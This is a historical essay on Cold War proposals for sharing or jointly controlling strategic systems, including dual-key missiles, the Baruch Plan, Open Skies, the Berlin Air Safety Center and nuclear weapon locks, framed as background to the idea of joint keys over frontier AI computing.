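# Proposals for Rival Powers to Share or Jointly Staff Strategic Systems, from the Cold War to Joint AI Keys

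## What rivals can share, from a warning message to a joint key

During and after the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, several times proposed sharing or jointly running strategic systems, meaning weapons, sensors or command systems on which a state's survival in a major war depends. The proposals covered locks for nuclear weapons, missile defences, crisis management centres, and early warning systems, the satellites and radars that detect missile launches and report them to national leaders. A few of the plans worked, but in most cases one government refused, the two built separate national arrangements instead, or they signed an agreement and never carried it out. A joint AI key is a similar, recent proposal, under which specified frontier AI computing would run only if each of several keyholders, here rival states, authorised it. Frontier AI means the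 most capable AI models of the day, which need very large amounts of computing to train.

### Three dangers

A false alarm, a report of an attack that is not taking place, is dangerous because leaders have so little time to find out that it is false. A British *Aide Memoire* on nuclear retaliation, written when bombers were still the main threat, allowed for as little as forty minutes to decide, and its drafters expected ballistic missiles to shorten the warning further.

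The US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (June 1958) set out what each kind of warning would put in motion. Strategic warning meant intelligence that an enemy might intend to attack, early enough to bring forces to full readiness. Tactical warning meant information that an attack was under way or had already happened. On tactical warning, the head of the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, could send his alert aircraft towards their targets, but they could not pass a set line without further orders. The line gave some protection against a false alarm because bombers, unlike ballistic missiles, can turn back. Ballistic missiles and the systems that watch for them outlasted the Soviet Union. In June 2000, more than eight years after the Cold War ended, the US and Russia therefore agreed to open the Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC),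 a joint early warning centre in Moscow, to address a danger that dated from the Cold War.

Unauthorised use is the firing of a weapon by people who hold it but have no order from the national leadership. In the early 1960s Washington worried about this chiefly on its own side. According to the National Security Archive, an institute that publishes declassified records, American officials wanted permissive action links (PALs), locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code, partly to stop "a psychotic attempt to fire one". During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 President Kennedy ordered American personnel at the Jupiter missile bases in Turkey not to fire without his direct authorisation, even under attack. The History News Network recounts that an official assured him the instructions had already gone out, and Kennedy asked for them to be sent again.

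Each side also feared a deliberate first strike, in which the other would destroy most of the weapons that could hit back and survive the rest. This fear gives a government a reason to fire early, and its adversary, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier. Western weapons also added to the fear. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes Thor, an American missile in British service that crews had to raise and fuel before launch. One American critic likened such missiles to the fleet tied up at Pearl Harbor. Britain's Labour Party considered Thor a first-strike weapon, and the Conservative defence minister who retired it conceded that it could never be a satisfactory second-strike weapon. Missile defences increase the same fear, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the victim has left after a first strike.

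Measures against one of these dangers can make another worse. Extra checks and keyholders make anyone less likely to fire by mistake or without orders, but they also slow the response to a real attack, which makes the force a more tempting target.

### Five degrees of sharing

Governments have proposed to share strategic systems to very different depths:

1. **Notifying the other side.** Each state sends messages from its own office, as through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the separate national message centres that Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987.
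2. **Exchanging processed data.** Each state passes on what its sensors have detected after filtering it, as the JDEC was meant to do with missile launches.
3. **Transferring technology.** One state gives the other the means to build or run a system of its own, as Ronald Reagan offered to do with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American research programme on missile defence announced in 1983.
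4. **Co-staffing a facility.** Personnel of both rival states work the same shift in one building, as some American plans of the 1980s for a crisis centre envisaged.
5. **Requiring joint consent.** A system works only if both states agree, as with the Thor missiles in Britain.

What a partner gains depends on its rights as well as on the depth of sharing. It may have the right to see what the other state's system reports, to take part in the work, or to block the system's use. Notification and data exchange let a partner see only what the sender chooses to pass on. Co-staffing also lets its people take part, but an officer at a shared console cannot stop a launch order sent down another country's chain of command. Only joint consent gives a partner the right to block. Technology transfer gives the recipient a system of its own but no right over the giver's.

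A country can participate fully in missile warning, and even run the radar, without gaining control over anyone's missiles. Under an agreement between the UK Government (1960) and the US government, the Royal Air Force commanded and ran a missile warning station at Fylingdales in Yorkshire according to a joint plan.

A right to block also comes in two forms, a promise to ask first or hardware without which the weapon will not fire. The Western allies argued for decades over the difference between them.

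### Dual keys among allies

A dual key is an arrangement in which a weapon can be fired only if two states both consent. It differs from the two-man rule, which requires at least two authorised people to take part in every handling or use of a nuclear weapon but allows both to serve the same government.

Thor is the clearest case. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1958), Britain would own and man the missiles, the United States would keep full ownership, custody and control of the warheads, and launching would be "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". Duncan Sandys, the Minister of Defence, put this more strongly in the Commons two days after the signing. He promised that no launch could happen without a joint positive decision, and stressed that he meant a decision by governments, not military commanders (Hansard, 1958).

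Sixty Thor missiles went to sites in England, each with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. Launch orders would have come through two channels, one from Strategic Air Command and one from the Air Ministry in London through RAF Bomber Command. At the end of a fifteen-minute countdown, an RAF officer and a US Air Force officer would each have turned a key. The British key began the launch and the American key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike by not ordering its officer to turn the key.

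The first plans kept the warheads in storage, and crews would have needed between 24 and 57 hours to make the missiles ready. British intelligence expected perhaps 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so the decision was made in May 1960 to fit the warheads permanently. That made it harder for the United States to claim custody of them. Officials explained to Secretary of State Christian Herter that if the only real control was possession of one firing key, the ally with the other key could equally claim exclusive custody.

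That same year an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers corrected the fault in every missile, but another launch officer remembered looking for ways round the dual key as "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott think it perhaps not impossible that a British crew could have armed a missile without American consent in a crisis, since Thor never had PALs. They find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have launched one without the British, because only one American serviceman took part in each launch. Britain's veto was therefore more secure in practice, though the two were formally equal.

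American bombers at British bases had no second key. In December 1950 President Truman promised Prime Minister Attlee that he would consult London before any use of the bomb, except when America itself had been attacked, but then refused to put this in writing. By January 1952 a public formula made use of the bases a matter for joint decision "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". The National Security Archive (2005) calls that last phrase an escape clause, and its documents support this reading. Washington would not accept a veto over its nuclear forces, even those in Britain, where it judged that a sudden attack required a fast response. The 1958 procedure had the president and the prime minister speak to each other personally. Their successors updated and reaffirmed it, according to *A matter of joint decision*, a history of the agreement, but it still relied on the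 two leaders talking by telephone.

In 1958 the Italian government agreed to take thirty Jupiter missiles. The next year it told parliament that their use would require Italian consent, but refused to show the Senate the agreement. De Andreis, in *The Nuclear Debate in Italy*, describes a classic dual key in which the base, the crews and the missiles were Italian and the warheads stayed in American custody. By 1961 the government wanted the same right of consent for all American nuclear weapons on Italian soil, and to know how many there were.

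In July the US State Department (1961) instructed its embassy to resist giving a written bilateral promise. The department worried that other allies might ask for the same, and that the promise could easily bring requests for physical controls to make it effective, which might slow NATO's response in an emergency. But in a September telegram to the US State Department (1961), the embassy sided with General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who thought the United States could not legitimately deny the request. The embassy did suggest softening the promise by writing "consultation" where the Jupiter agreement had "agreement", a change Norstad favoured.

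Italy got stronger wording. Under the notes of January 1962, which survive in the US Embassy in Rome's *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* (1962), both governments had to agree to any decision to use the weapons. Italy would also learn how many weapons were scheduled for its territory, and its forces would guard the stores from outside and transport the weapons within the country. This one exchange of notes therefore gave Italy some right to see, to take part and to block. However, the notes did not provide for any new lock or key, and American personnel kept custody of the weapons.

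The quarrel over one word reflected a problem that no drafting could remove, which was that an ally with a share in the decision to use nuclear weapons could also block their use. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a study of how NATO would have decided on nuclear use, quotes a 1958 American policy paper that called it imperative not to let any ally appear to hold a veto, for fear of weakening deterrence. Europeans were also ambivalent. A veto might restrain the Americans, but several vetoes might leave Europe undefended, and West German officials preferred a quick decision in Washington to a slow one in the alliance. Even the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Procedure for the decision to use nuclear weapons* (1961) did not require unanimity. For any use other than a reply to attack, it proposed a majority that had to include the United States.

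NATO settled in 1962 for guidelines that tied consultation to the time available. Members expected very little consultation after a Soviet nuclear attack, anticipated it after a large conventional attack, and required it only in more ambiguous cases. Two decades later, when American cruise missiles were coming to Britain, British officials considered moving from "joint decision" to "joint control", under which Britain would hold a second key. They rejected the idea because it would imply that Britain had lost confidence in the Americans, and because Italy would insist on a key too.

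### The missing case

All of these keyholders were allies facing a common enemy. No known arrangement has given two rival states each a key to the same nuclear weapon, and the allied record suggests why. The problem of the safety catch is much worse between rivals, because a rival with a key could block retaliation against itself. The embarrassment the British felt in 1983 about admitting distrust would not be an obstacle, since rivals' distrust is no secret.

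The nearest thing to an exception came with the break-up of the Soviet Union in December 1991, which left strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In the founding texts, printed in the Council of Europe's *Agreements establishing the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1994), the signatories promise "joint control over nuclear weapons" and leave the procedure to a special agreement. A summary printed with them says the Russian president would decide on the use of weapons in Belarus and Ukraine until they were eliminated. Interfax's *30 years ago* (2021) adds that he was to decide in agreement with the other leaders. The matter looked less settled at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Won't Launch 1st Strike, 4 States Pledge* reported that the four states still had to agree on who could order the weapons' use, and that Kazakhstan seemed unready to hand over control of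 the weapons on its territory.

Kazakhstan did obtain a right to block, at least on paper. A Russian-Kazakh text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Nuclear Doctrine and Policy* requires the approval of Kazakhstan's president for any use of the weapons there. The same clause makes Russia the guarantor of the technical measures against unauthorised use and mentions no second key. The states involved were also partners dissolving a common army, not adversaries with missiles aimed at each other. Belarus and Ukraine had already undertaken to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

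## Joint atomic ownership, Open Skies and the Berlin air control room, 1945 to 1960

Rival states have never each held a key to the same nuclear weapon, but in 1946 the United States offered to go further by giving up its bombs and handing the plants that made them to an international body that would include the Soviet Union. This went beyond any of the five degrees of sharing, because neither state would have kept a system of its own. In 1955 President Eisenhower made a smaller offer, Open Skies, which would have let each side photograph the other from the air. The Soviet Union did not accept either offer. Yet throughout these years, and until 1990, Soviet and Western officers worked together in a Berlin office that handled flights to the city.

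### A single owner for the atom

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation, led the advisers who drafted most of the committee's report, the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Acheson's covering letter is dated 17 March.

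*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) expressed doubt that inspection alone could work. A bomb and a power station begin with the same ore and need many of the same plants, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what its operators intended. The report's chapter on the functions of the new body argued that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to detect the misuse of a lawful one. The report therefore proposed to ban states from the dangerous activities themselves, so that a government that mined uranium would be breaking the rules whatever it planned to do with the ore.

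An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, mine them, run the refineries and hold the stockpiles. It would also build and run the reactors and separation plants that produce bomb material, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would do its own research on atomic explosives so that it would be the first to know if some other material was dangerous. States and private bodies could do everything else under licence, including running small research reactors, producing radioactive isotopes and, some years later, generating power. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which was hard to use in a bomb without further processing. Its scientists would visit the licensed laboratories to help with the work, and would also see what was going on there.

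The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, to keep a strategic balance. If a government seized the plants on its soil, other governments would know at once and could seize the plants on their own soil. The plan therefore offered warning of a new atomic bomb, but could not guarantee that nobody would build one. The warning might be short. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American plan to the United Nations, thought a state could produce a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, and sooner if it had prepared in secret.

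### Who would give up what, and when

The transition chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) fixed only the first step. The Authority had to begin with raw materials, because it could not account for the fuel without knowing where the uranium was, and its geologists would need access to every member's territory to find out. The chapter left most of the remaining order to negotiation, including the dates on which the United States would hand over Hanford, Oak Ridge, its bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and its stocks of bombs and bomb material. According to the report, the timing might decide whether states accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked.

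The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed releasing American secrets in three stages. Delegates at the United Nations would get enough theory to understand the plan. The Authority would get more when it was ready to begin work, and information about weapons only when it took up weapons research. The report estimated that releasing theory early might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps no significant time, because the rival would still need a major industrial programme. It expected the American lead to shrink greatly within five to twenty years anyway. It also reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still have plants on its soil and would be in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", an assurance that gave Moscow a reason to distrust the plan.

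Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946 to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve states. In the speech, from Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the international authority but was much firmer about the order. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after states had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violators. He listed five offences:

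1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
2. possessing or separating bomb material illegally
3. seizing a plant or other property of the authority
4. wilfully interfering with its work
5. running a dangerous project without its licence

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if none of its five permanent members objected. Baruch wanted to remove this veto for atomic violations alone, because a violator might have a bomb before the Council finished debating. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, other delegates received the speech warmly but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

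### Gromyko's order and the vote

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed taking the steps in reverse order. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), his draft convention required signatories never to use atomic weapons, to forbid anyone to make or keep them, and to destroy all stocks within three months of signing. Only the United States had any stocks at the time. Gromyko also proposed two committees, one on exchanging scientific information and the other on policing and sanctions.

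Either order would have exposed one side while the other waited. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have admitted uranium surveyors and given up its own atomic programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check that no other state was building them. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, attributes the American refusal partly to fear of the Soviet army, which the bombs helped to counter while American forces in Europe were shrinking fast. Because only the United States had bombs in 1946, the two sides could not disarm in matching batches, as two nuclear powers could have tried to do, and no sequence could have made their sacrifices equal at every step.

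In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko said that American insistence on agreeing controls before a ban had wasted eight months, during which the United States had kept making bombs and using them for political pressure. He argued that states could ban the weapon immediately and work out inspection afterwards, just as they had already banned gas and bacteriological warfare. The comparison was weak because the ban on gas forbade only its use in war and left states free to keep stocks. Baruch had warned in his speech against this kind of renunciation without guarantees.

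Gromyko also defended the veto. He agreed that violators should be punished, but only under the Charter's existing rule. Dropping that rule, he said, meant assuming from the start that the great powers would be the ones to cheat. That was a reasonable assumption, since they were the states best able to build a bomb. Even so, Baruch's clause would probably have gained Washington little, because punishing a great power might well have meant war, and no vote could have made that easy. The Commission's final report also recognised that a grave violation might give states the right to defend themselves without the Council's permission. Moscow, however, would have lost its only protection against being outvoted, since it was usually in a small minority at the United Nations.

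International ownership was another obstacle. In March 1947, Gromyko told the Council that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs (*Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, Papers Past). Stalin's government was so secretive that foreign managers on its territory were even worse for it than inspectors.

The two sides did come closer on inspection. In July 1946 Gromyko said its importance was greatly exaggerated, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that they appeared to oppose verification altogether. Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that on 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to approve a call for permanent international control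 with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later. By the end of December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote.

The Commission approved the report by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946). The states in favour were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. Kihss's account shows that the order of steps was still in dispute, although he thought the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. Gromyko repeated his demand for an early ban that morning, while the report placed the ban inside a single treaty covering the whole control system. The vote only sent the report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

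The plan had effectively failed by early 1947, though the debate continued. In November 1948 Moscow was still instructing its delegates that the proposed production quotas would be useless unless the weapons were banned first.

A better schedule would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Some forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. This is a late recollection, but it fits the fact that both governments kept working on bombs throughout the talks.

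### Open Skies

By 1955 both the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower no longer asked either to give them up. At the Geneva summit on 21 July he proposed that the two countries exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. If neither could assemble its forces for a surprise attack unnoticed, both would have less reason to fear one.

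Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, first responded with some interest, but Eisenhower recalled in his memoirs that Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, told him over drinks that the idea was simply a plot to spy on the Soviet Union. In one sense it was, since the flights were meant to show each side what the other had. The exchange would also have been unequal, because a Soviet officer could already learn a good deal about American bases from newspapers and published maps, while American planners knew little about where Soviet forces were. Photographs would have helped the Americans choose targets, and might also have shown them that the Soviet Union had fewer long-range bombers than they feared.

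The Soviet leadership preferred to station observers at fixed ground posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. These observers might warn of an army on the move without mapping the rest of the country. In December 1955 the UN General Assembly urged states to consider both Open Skies and the ground posts, but the American and Soviet governments never agreed to combine them.

The United States then photographed Soviet territory without permission, using U-2 spy planes that began flying over it in July 1956. Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960. Khrushchev's charge of espionage looked better founded after that, but the flights had given Washington much of the intelligence it had offered to trade for.

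In 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the Security Council that American bombers were flying towards its territory over the Arctic in response to mistaken radar warnings, and that such flights could start a war. The United States responded with a smaller version of its earlier offer, an international inspection zone in the Arctic to guard against surprise attack, which the Soviet Union vetoed. Agreement came only after the Cold War, with the Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, which allowed unarmed observation flights with approved cameras and officers of the observed state on board. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

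### Four desks in Berlin

In November 1945 the four powers occupying Germany agreed on three air corridors across the Soviet zone to Berlin. Pan Am Historical Foundation's *A Dangerous Game* traces the Berlin Air Safety Center to the same agreement. According to the 6941st Guard Battalion's *287th MP Company BASC*, the centre opened in February 1946 in the building of the Allied Control Authority, the joint government of occupied Germany. It was responsible for the safety of aircraft in the corridors and in a control zone around the city, extending 20 miles from the centre and up to 10,000 feet.

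Each power had a chief controller, a deputy and a duty controller, all air force officers, and the centre operated around the clock. According to Fandom's *Berlin Air Safety Center*, the Soviet shift consisted of a controller and an interpreter. An undated Time magazine article describes an American, a Briton, a Frenchman and a Russian working together at four large wooden desks, almost as if there were no Cold War. In the 1980s, American plans for a crisis centre again included mixed shifts.

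Before a Western aircraft flew to Berlin, a Western controller gave the flight details to the Soviet officer, who could check them against Soviet flights in the area. OPSGROUP's *Berlin's Air Corridors* lists three answers the centre could give to a request to cross East Germany: permission with a guarantee of safety, permission without one, or refusal. The 1945 agreement allowed Western aircraft to fly in the corridors without prior notice, so the Western powers did not accept that they needed permission there and treated the message to the Soviet desk as a safety notification. A Soviet refusal was therefore only a warning, and Soviet fighters would have had to force the aircraft down to stop it.

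Controllers at Tempelhof airport in West Berlin, not the Soviet officer, directed Western aircraft in flight. A chart photographed for the Department of Defense (1987) shows how the French, British and Americans divided the three corridors among themselves.

The centre's first serious test came in 1948. In March the Soviet delegation walked out of the Allied Control Council, the highest organ of the occupation, and from June Soviet forces blocked the road, rail and water routes to West Berlin. The Western powers supplied the city by air until the blockade ended in May 1949. Soviet officers stayed at their desk in the safety centre throughout, and Western controllers kept telling them about the airlift's flights. The Soviet Union had agreed to the air routes in writing, but the Western powers had no comparable document for the roads and railways. Soviet pilots harassed the airlift, but Moscow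 did not try to close the corridors by force.

The centre gave each government a place to make claims and protests, but it could not control how either side's pilots behaved. In April 1948 a Soviet fighter collided with a British airliner near Gatow airfield in Berlin, killing everyone on both aircraft. In 1952 two Soviet MiG-15s attacked an Air France airliner in one of the corridors and damaged it so badly that the pilot made an emergency landing at Tempelhof. In early 1962 the Soviet controller tried to reserve blocks of corridor airspace for Soviet military flights. The Western powers refused to recognise the reservations and kept flying, and the Soviet side eventually gave up.

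The safety centre probably lasted because both sides gained from it, even when they wanted opposite things in Berlin. Time argued that the system committed the Soviet Union to tacitly recognising the Western right to fly. In return, Moscow got advance notice of Western flights over East Germany, where it had many troops, and kept an official post in West Berlin. If it had left, it would have lost both without stopping the flights. Handing its desk to East Germany would not have worked either, because the Western powers refused to recognise East German authority over the corridors. The only other four-power body in Berlin to survive as long into the Cold War was Spandau Prison, which closed after its last inmate, Rudolf Hess, died in 1987. The safety centre closed on 31 December 1990, after the four powers had given up their responsibilities in the city.

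The centre was not a strategic system, because no state's survival in a major war depended on it. The strongest argument for counting it as one is that West Berlin depended on the air corridors, and a mistaken attack on an airliner there might have led to war. But the shared room held information about individual flights, most of which Soviet radar could have detected anyway. It gave neither side access to the other's bombers or attack-warning network. Baruch's proposed authority would have taken over the means of making atomic bombs, and Open Skies would have exposed where each side kept its forces. By contrast, a government could leave the centre at any time without weakening its defences, which made it much easier to stay.

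## Telling the Soviets about nuclear weapon locks, 1961 to 1987

Between 1961 and 1963 American officials let the Soviet government know that the United States was developing locks for nuclear weapons, known as PALs, and what it wanted them to prevent. They shared the idea but not the devices, drawings or codes. Although the information concerned nuclear weapons, it was almost as harmless to share as the flight details in Berlin. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, but how much these owed to the Americans is still uncertain. The episode was largely a success, as Washington got its message across while giving up very little.

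### What the lock interrupts

Governments have published little about how PALs work, so much of the public account comes from outsiders. Bellovin, a computer scientist who had never held a security clearance, based his account in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) on laboratory reports, declassified papers and the literature on weapon safety. He concluded that he still knew nothing definite about the mechanism. The early design principle is clearer because a memo about it has since become public.

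An implosion bomb goes off when conventional explosives squeeze its core. The detonators in those explosives need a sudden, very large current from a device that the weapon's arming circuits must first charge. In January 1961 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described a lock that would interrupt those circuits. A small decoder deep inside the weapon would connect by cable to a socket that a crew could reach. A switch in the decoder would keep the circuits disconnected, so the device could not charge until the right coded signal came through the socket.

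Breaking the circuit at this early stage required fewer switches than blocking it next to the detonators. One bomb of the period had 92 detonation points and would have needed a switch for each. Breaking the circuit early also kept the weapon from being charged, and a charged weapon is dangerous even if something still blocks the last step.

Some early locks were purely mechanical. A combination lock could block a circuit, block access to the arming mechanism, or cover the socket for the arming plug, without which the weapon would not work. The first had three digits. Later versions had four, so two people could each know half the combination, which built the two-man rule into the lock.

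Someone who steals a locked weapon can look for the code or try to bypass the lock, and early PALs were vulnerable to bypassing. Engineers had simply attached the locks to the weapon's electrical circuits, so a technician who knew which wires mattered could connect those wires directly. Designers responded by burying the switch deeper in the weapon and giving some switches misleading markings to confuse anyone without the manual. A thief would then have had to take the weapon apart and reassemble it, which was possible but would have taken time.

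In 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory began work on a weapon that would disable itself if anyone tampered with its lock. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, in their history *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), date the proof that this could work to 1964. In later weapons, a protective skin surrounds the lock or the entire weapon, and breaking through it does damage that only the weapons plant can repair. Designers also limited the number of wrong codes anyone could enter, because a thief with enough time could otherwise try all 10,000 possibilities for a four-digit code.

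The public record describes these main types:

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 or 5 | Mechanical; covers a socket, breaks a circuit or blocks access to the arming parts |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads; crews enter the code with a portable unit |
| Category B | 4 digits | For bombs; works from the cockpit, and later models limit wrong tries |
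| Category C | 6 digits | Disables the weapon after too many wrong codes; possibly just a late form of category B |
| Category D | 6 digits, several codes | One message can unlock a chosen group of weapons; other codes serve for training or for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to category D, with at least some of the work done electronically |

Stein and Feaver wrote that no one could set off a weapon with a category D or F lock without the code, even if they had the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. Outsiders cannot test this claim or Bellovin's weaker one about category F alone, that bypassing the lock did not appear possible.

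The code for a PAL is also separate from the order to fire, so a crew needs both the code and an authenticated order. Military officers disliked PALs largely because a president who gave the order still had to make sure that the code reached the crew.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

The original worry was that allies might use nuclear weapons without American permission. Under American law only the president could authorise their use, but by 1960 many of the weapons in Europe were mounted on allied aircraft and missiles. An inspection team that included Agnew found German and Turkish planes on the runway, carrying working nuclear weapons and ready to take off with their own pilots. At the German airfield, the only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the team asked what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without permission, he said he would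 shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

Kennedy wondered whether control of this kind "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive. He and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans to fit PALs were under way.

Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, reviewed the choices in a memo of 29 May 1962, which is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He listed four purposes a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before:

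1. stopping a single deranged person from using a weapon
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat
4. making sure that an organised group or a foreign power could not use a weapon it had seized

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already met the first purpose in part, and that the new locks would probably meet it fully. He was also certain that the locks would deter troops from using the weapons in their charge without authority. He left the legal question out of his review. The fourth purpose could not be met in 1962, because it required a weapon that would destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. A foreign army that captured a locked weapon might therefore have been able to use it, given time and competent engineers.

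Wiesner priced five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert. It would cost $2.9 million and finish in June 1963. The largest covered every weapon assigned to allied forces and every American weapon committed to NATO, including those in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters. It would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. On 6 June Kennedy chose the largest. He also ordered urgent research into more capable locks, and told the Secretary of Defense to consult the State Department about the politics of locking weapons assigned to allies.

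The choice meant locking weapons that no ally had access to, so the order also guarded against the Americans who held them. There was some reason for this, as a general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, later said he used to worry that Power was not stable and could, under certain conditions, launch the force. But Kennedy's order applied only to weapons for NATO, not to Power's bombers and missiles in the United States.

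The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, saw a use for the locks where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but urged great caution about extending them to weapons solely in American custody. Wiesner replied that a higher headquarters could hold the combination in normal times and release it to the American officer on the spot if necessary, making the weapon as ready as it had been without a lock. Officials also replaced the device's original, more restrictive name with one that included "permissive", hoping the military would find it more acceptable.

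According to Bellovin, the generals eventually accepted locks because they could then move battlefield weapons close to the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Wiesner's memo suggests that the first locks gave only partial protection against this. The generals' reasoning still matters for what followed, because they accepted a safety device in order to spread their weapons more widely.

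Fitting the locks took far longer than Wiesner expected. In March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the work ahead of almost everything else. In July 1964, a month before the original completion date, the Department of Defense (1964) sent Bundy a revised schedule with requirements running to 1966. During a quarrel between two NATO members in 1974, presumably Greece and Turkey, the Secretary of Defense learned that many battlefield weapons still had no PALs. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks.

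### From a magazine article to Pugwash

American officials began recommending nuclear weapon locks, called permissive action links (PALs), to Moscow before the United States had fitted many to its own weapons. They started in 1961 with a magazine article written with the Pentagon's help. An article could reach Soviet readers without any American official addressing them, and it obliged neither government to reply.

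John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, gave the fullest statement about the locks in a public speech on arms restraint in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1962. Kennedy had signed his order six months earlier, and the Cuban missile crisis had ended only weeks before. American officials then pointed the speech out to Soviet diplomats to make sure Moscow noticed it.

In 1963 Americans raised the subject again with Soviet contacts in Chicago and at Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from both blocs met as private individuals. There are also reports of a film about the two-man rule, a safeguard that needed no secret technology. The evidence for the film is weaker than for McNaughton's speech, which he published.

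None of these contacts gave the Soviet Union a PAL. Kennedy's order and Wiesner's memo were secret and marked "Restricted Data", a category in American law for information about nuclear weapon design. The law allows officials to share such information with another country only under a formal agreement, and the United States had none with the Soviet Union. McNaughton could say that the United States was putting coded locks on its weapons and explain why, but he could not publish a wiring diagram.

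The Soviet Union already built hydrogen bombs, however, so the idea of a lock was most of what it needed. Soviet engineers knew their own arming circuits and could work out where to put a switch. They would have learned from the Americans that another nuclear power thought such a switch compatible with a force ready for war, and that its political leaders had overruled officers who disagreed. The hard part was protecting the switch from tampering, and the Americans would not have revealed how they did that, but the first American locks lacked this protection and a first Soviet lock could have done without it too.

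The disclosures may also have served to reassure Moscow somewhat about West Germany. Soviet leaders were extremely afraid of West Germany gaining any control over nuclear weapons, and West German pilots were already sitting in aircraft loaded with them. Moscow now heard that the Americans were locking those weapons, although Soviet officials had no way to check.

The disclosures went further than notification because the Soviets could use the information to build their own locks. But they fell well short of transferring technology, and they gave neither government any rights over the other's weapons. Washington could not learn through these contacts whether the Soviets had installed any locks, and it did not make its own programme conditional on their doing so.

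### The argument over helping

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist and strategist who advised the Kennedy administration, thought the idea of a PAL was simple and worth spreading. A Soviet missile fired without orders would have destroyed an American city as thoroughly as one fired on orders, so every lock on a Soviet weapon also protected Americans. Because the idea was simple, secrecy would not have kept it from Soviet engineers for long, and might only have delayed a safeguard that both sides wanted.

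Critics worried that safer weapons might make Moscow more willing to go to a fuller alert in a crisis. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union stored many of its warheads away from their missiles, a crude but effective safeguard that also made the force slow to use. Leaders who trusted their locks might have been willing to fit the warheads in a crisis, which would have given the United States less warning and a stronger reason to strike first.

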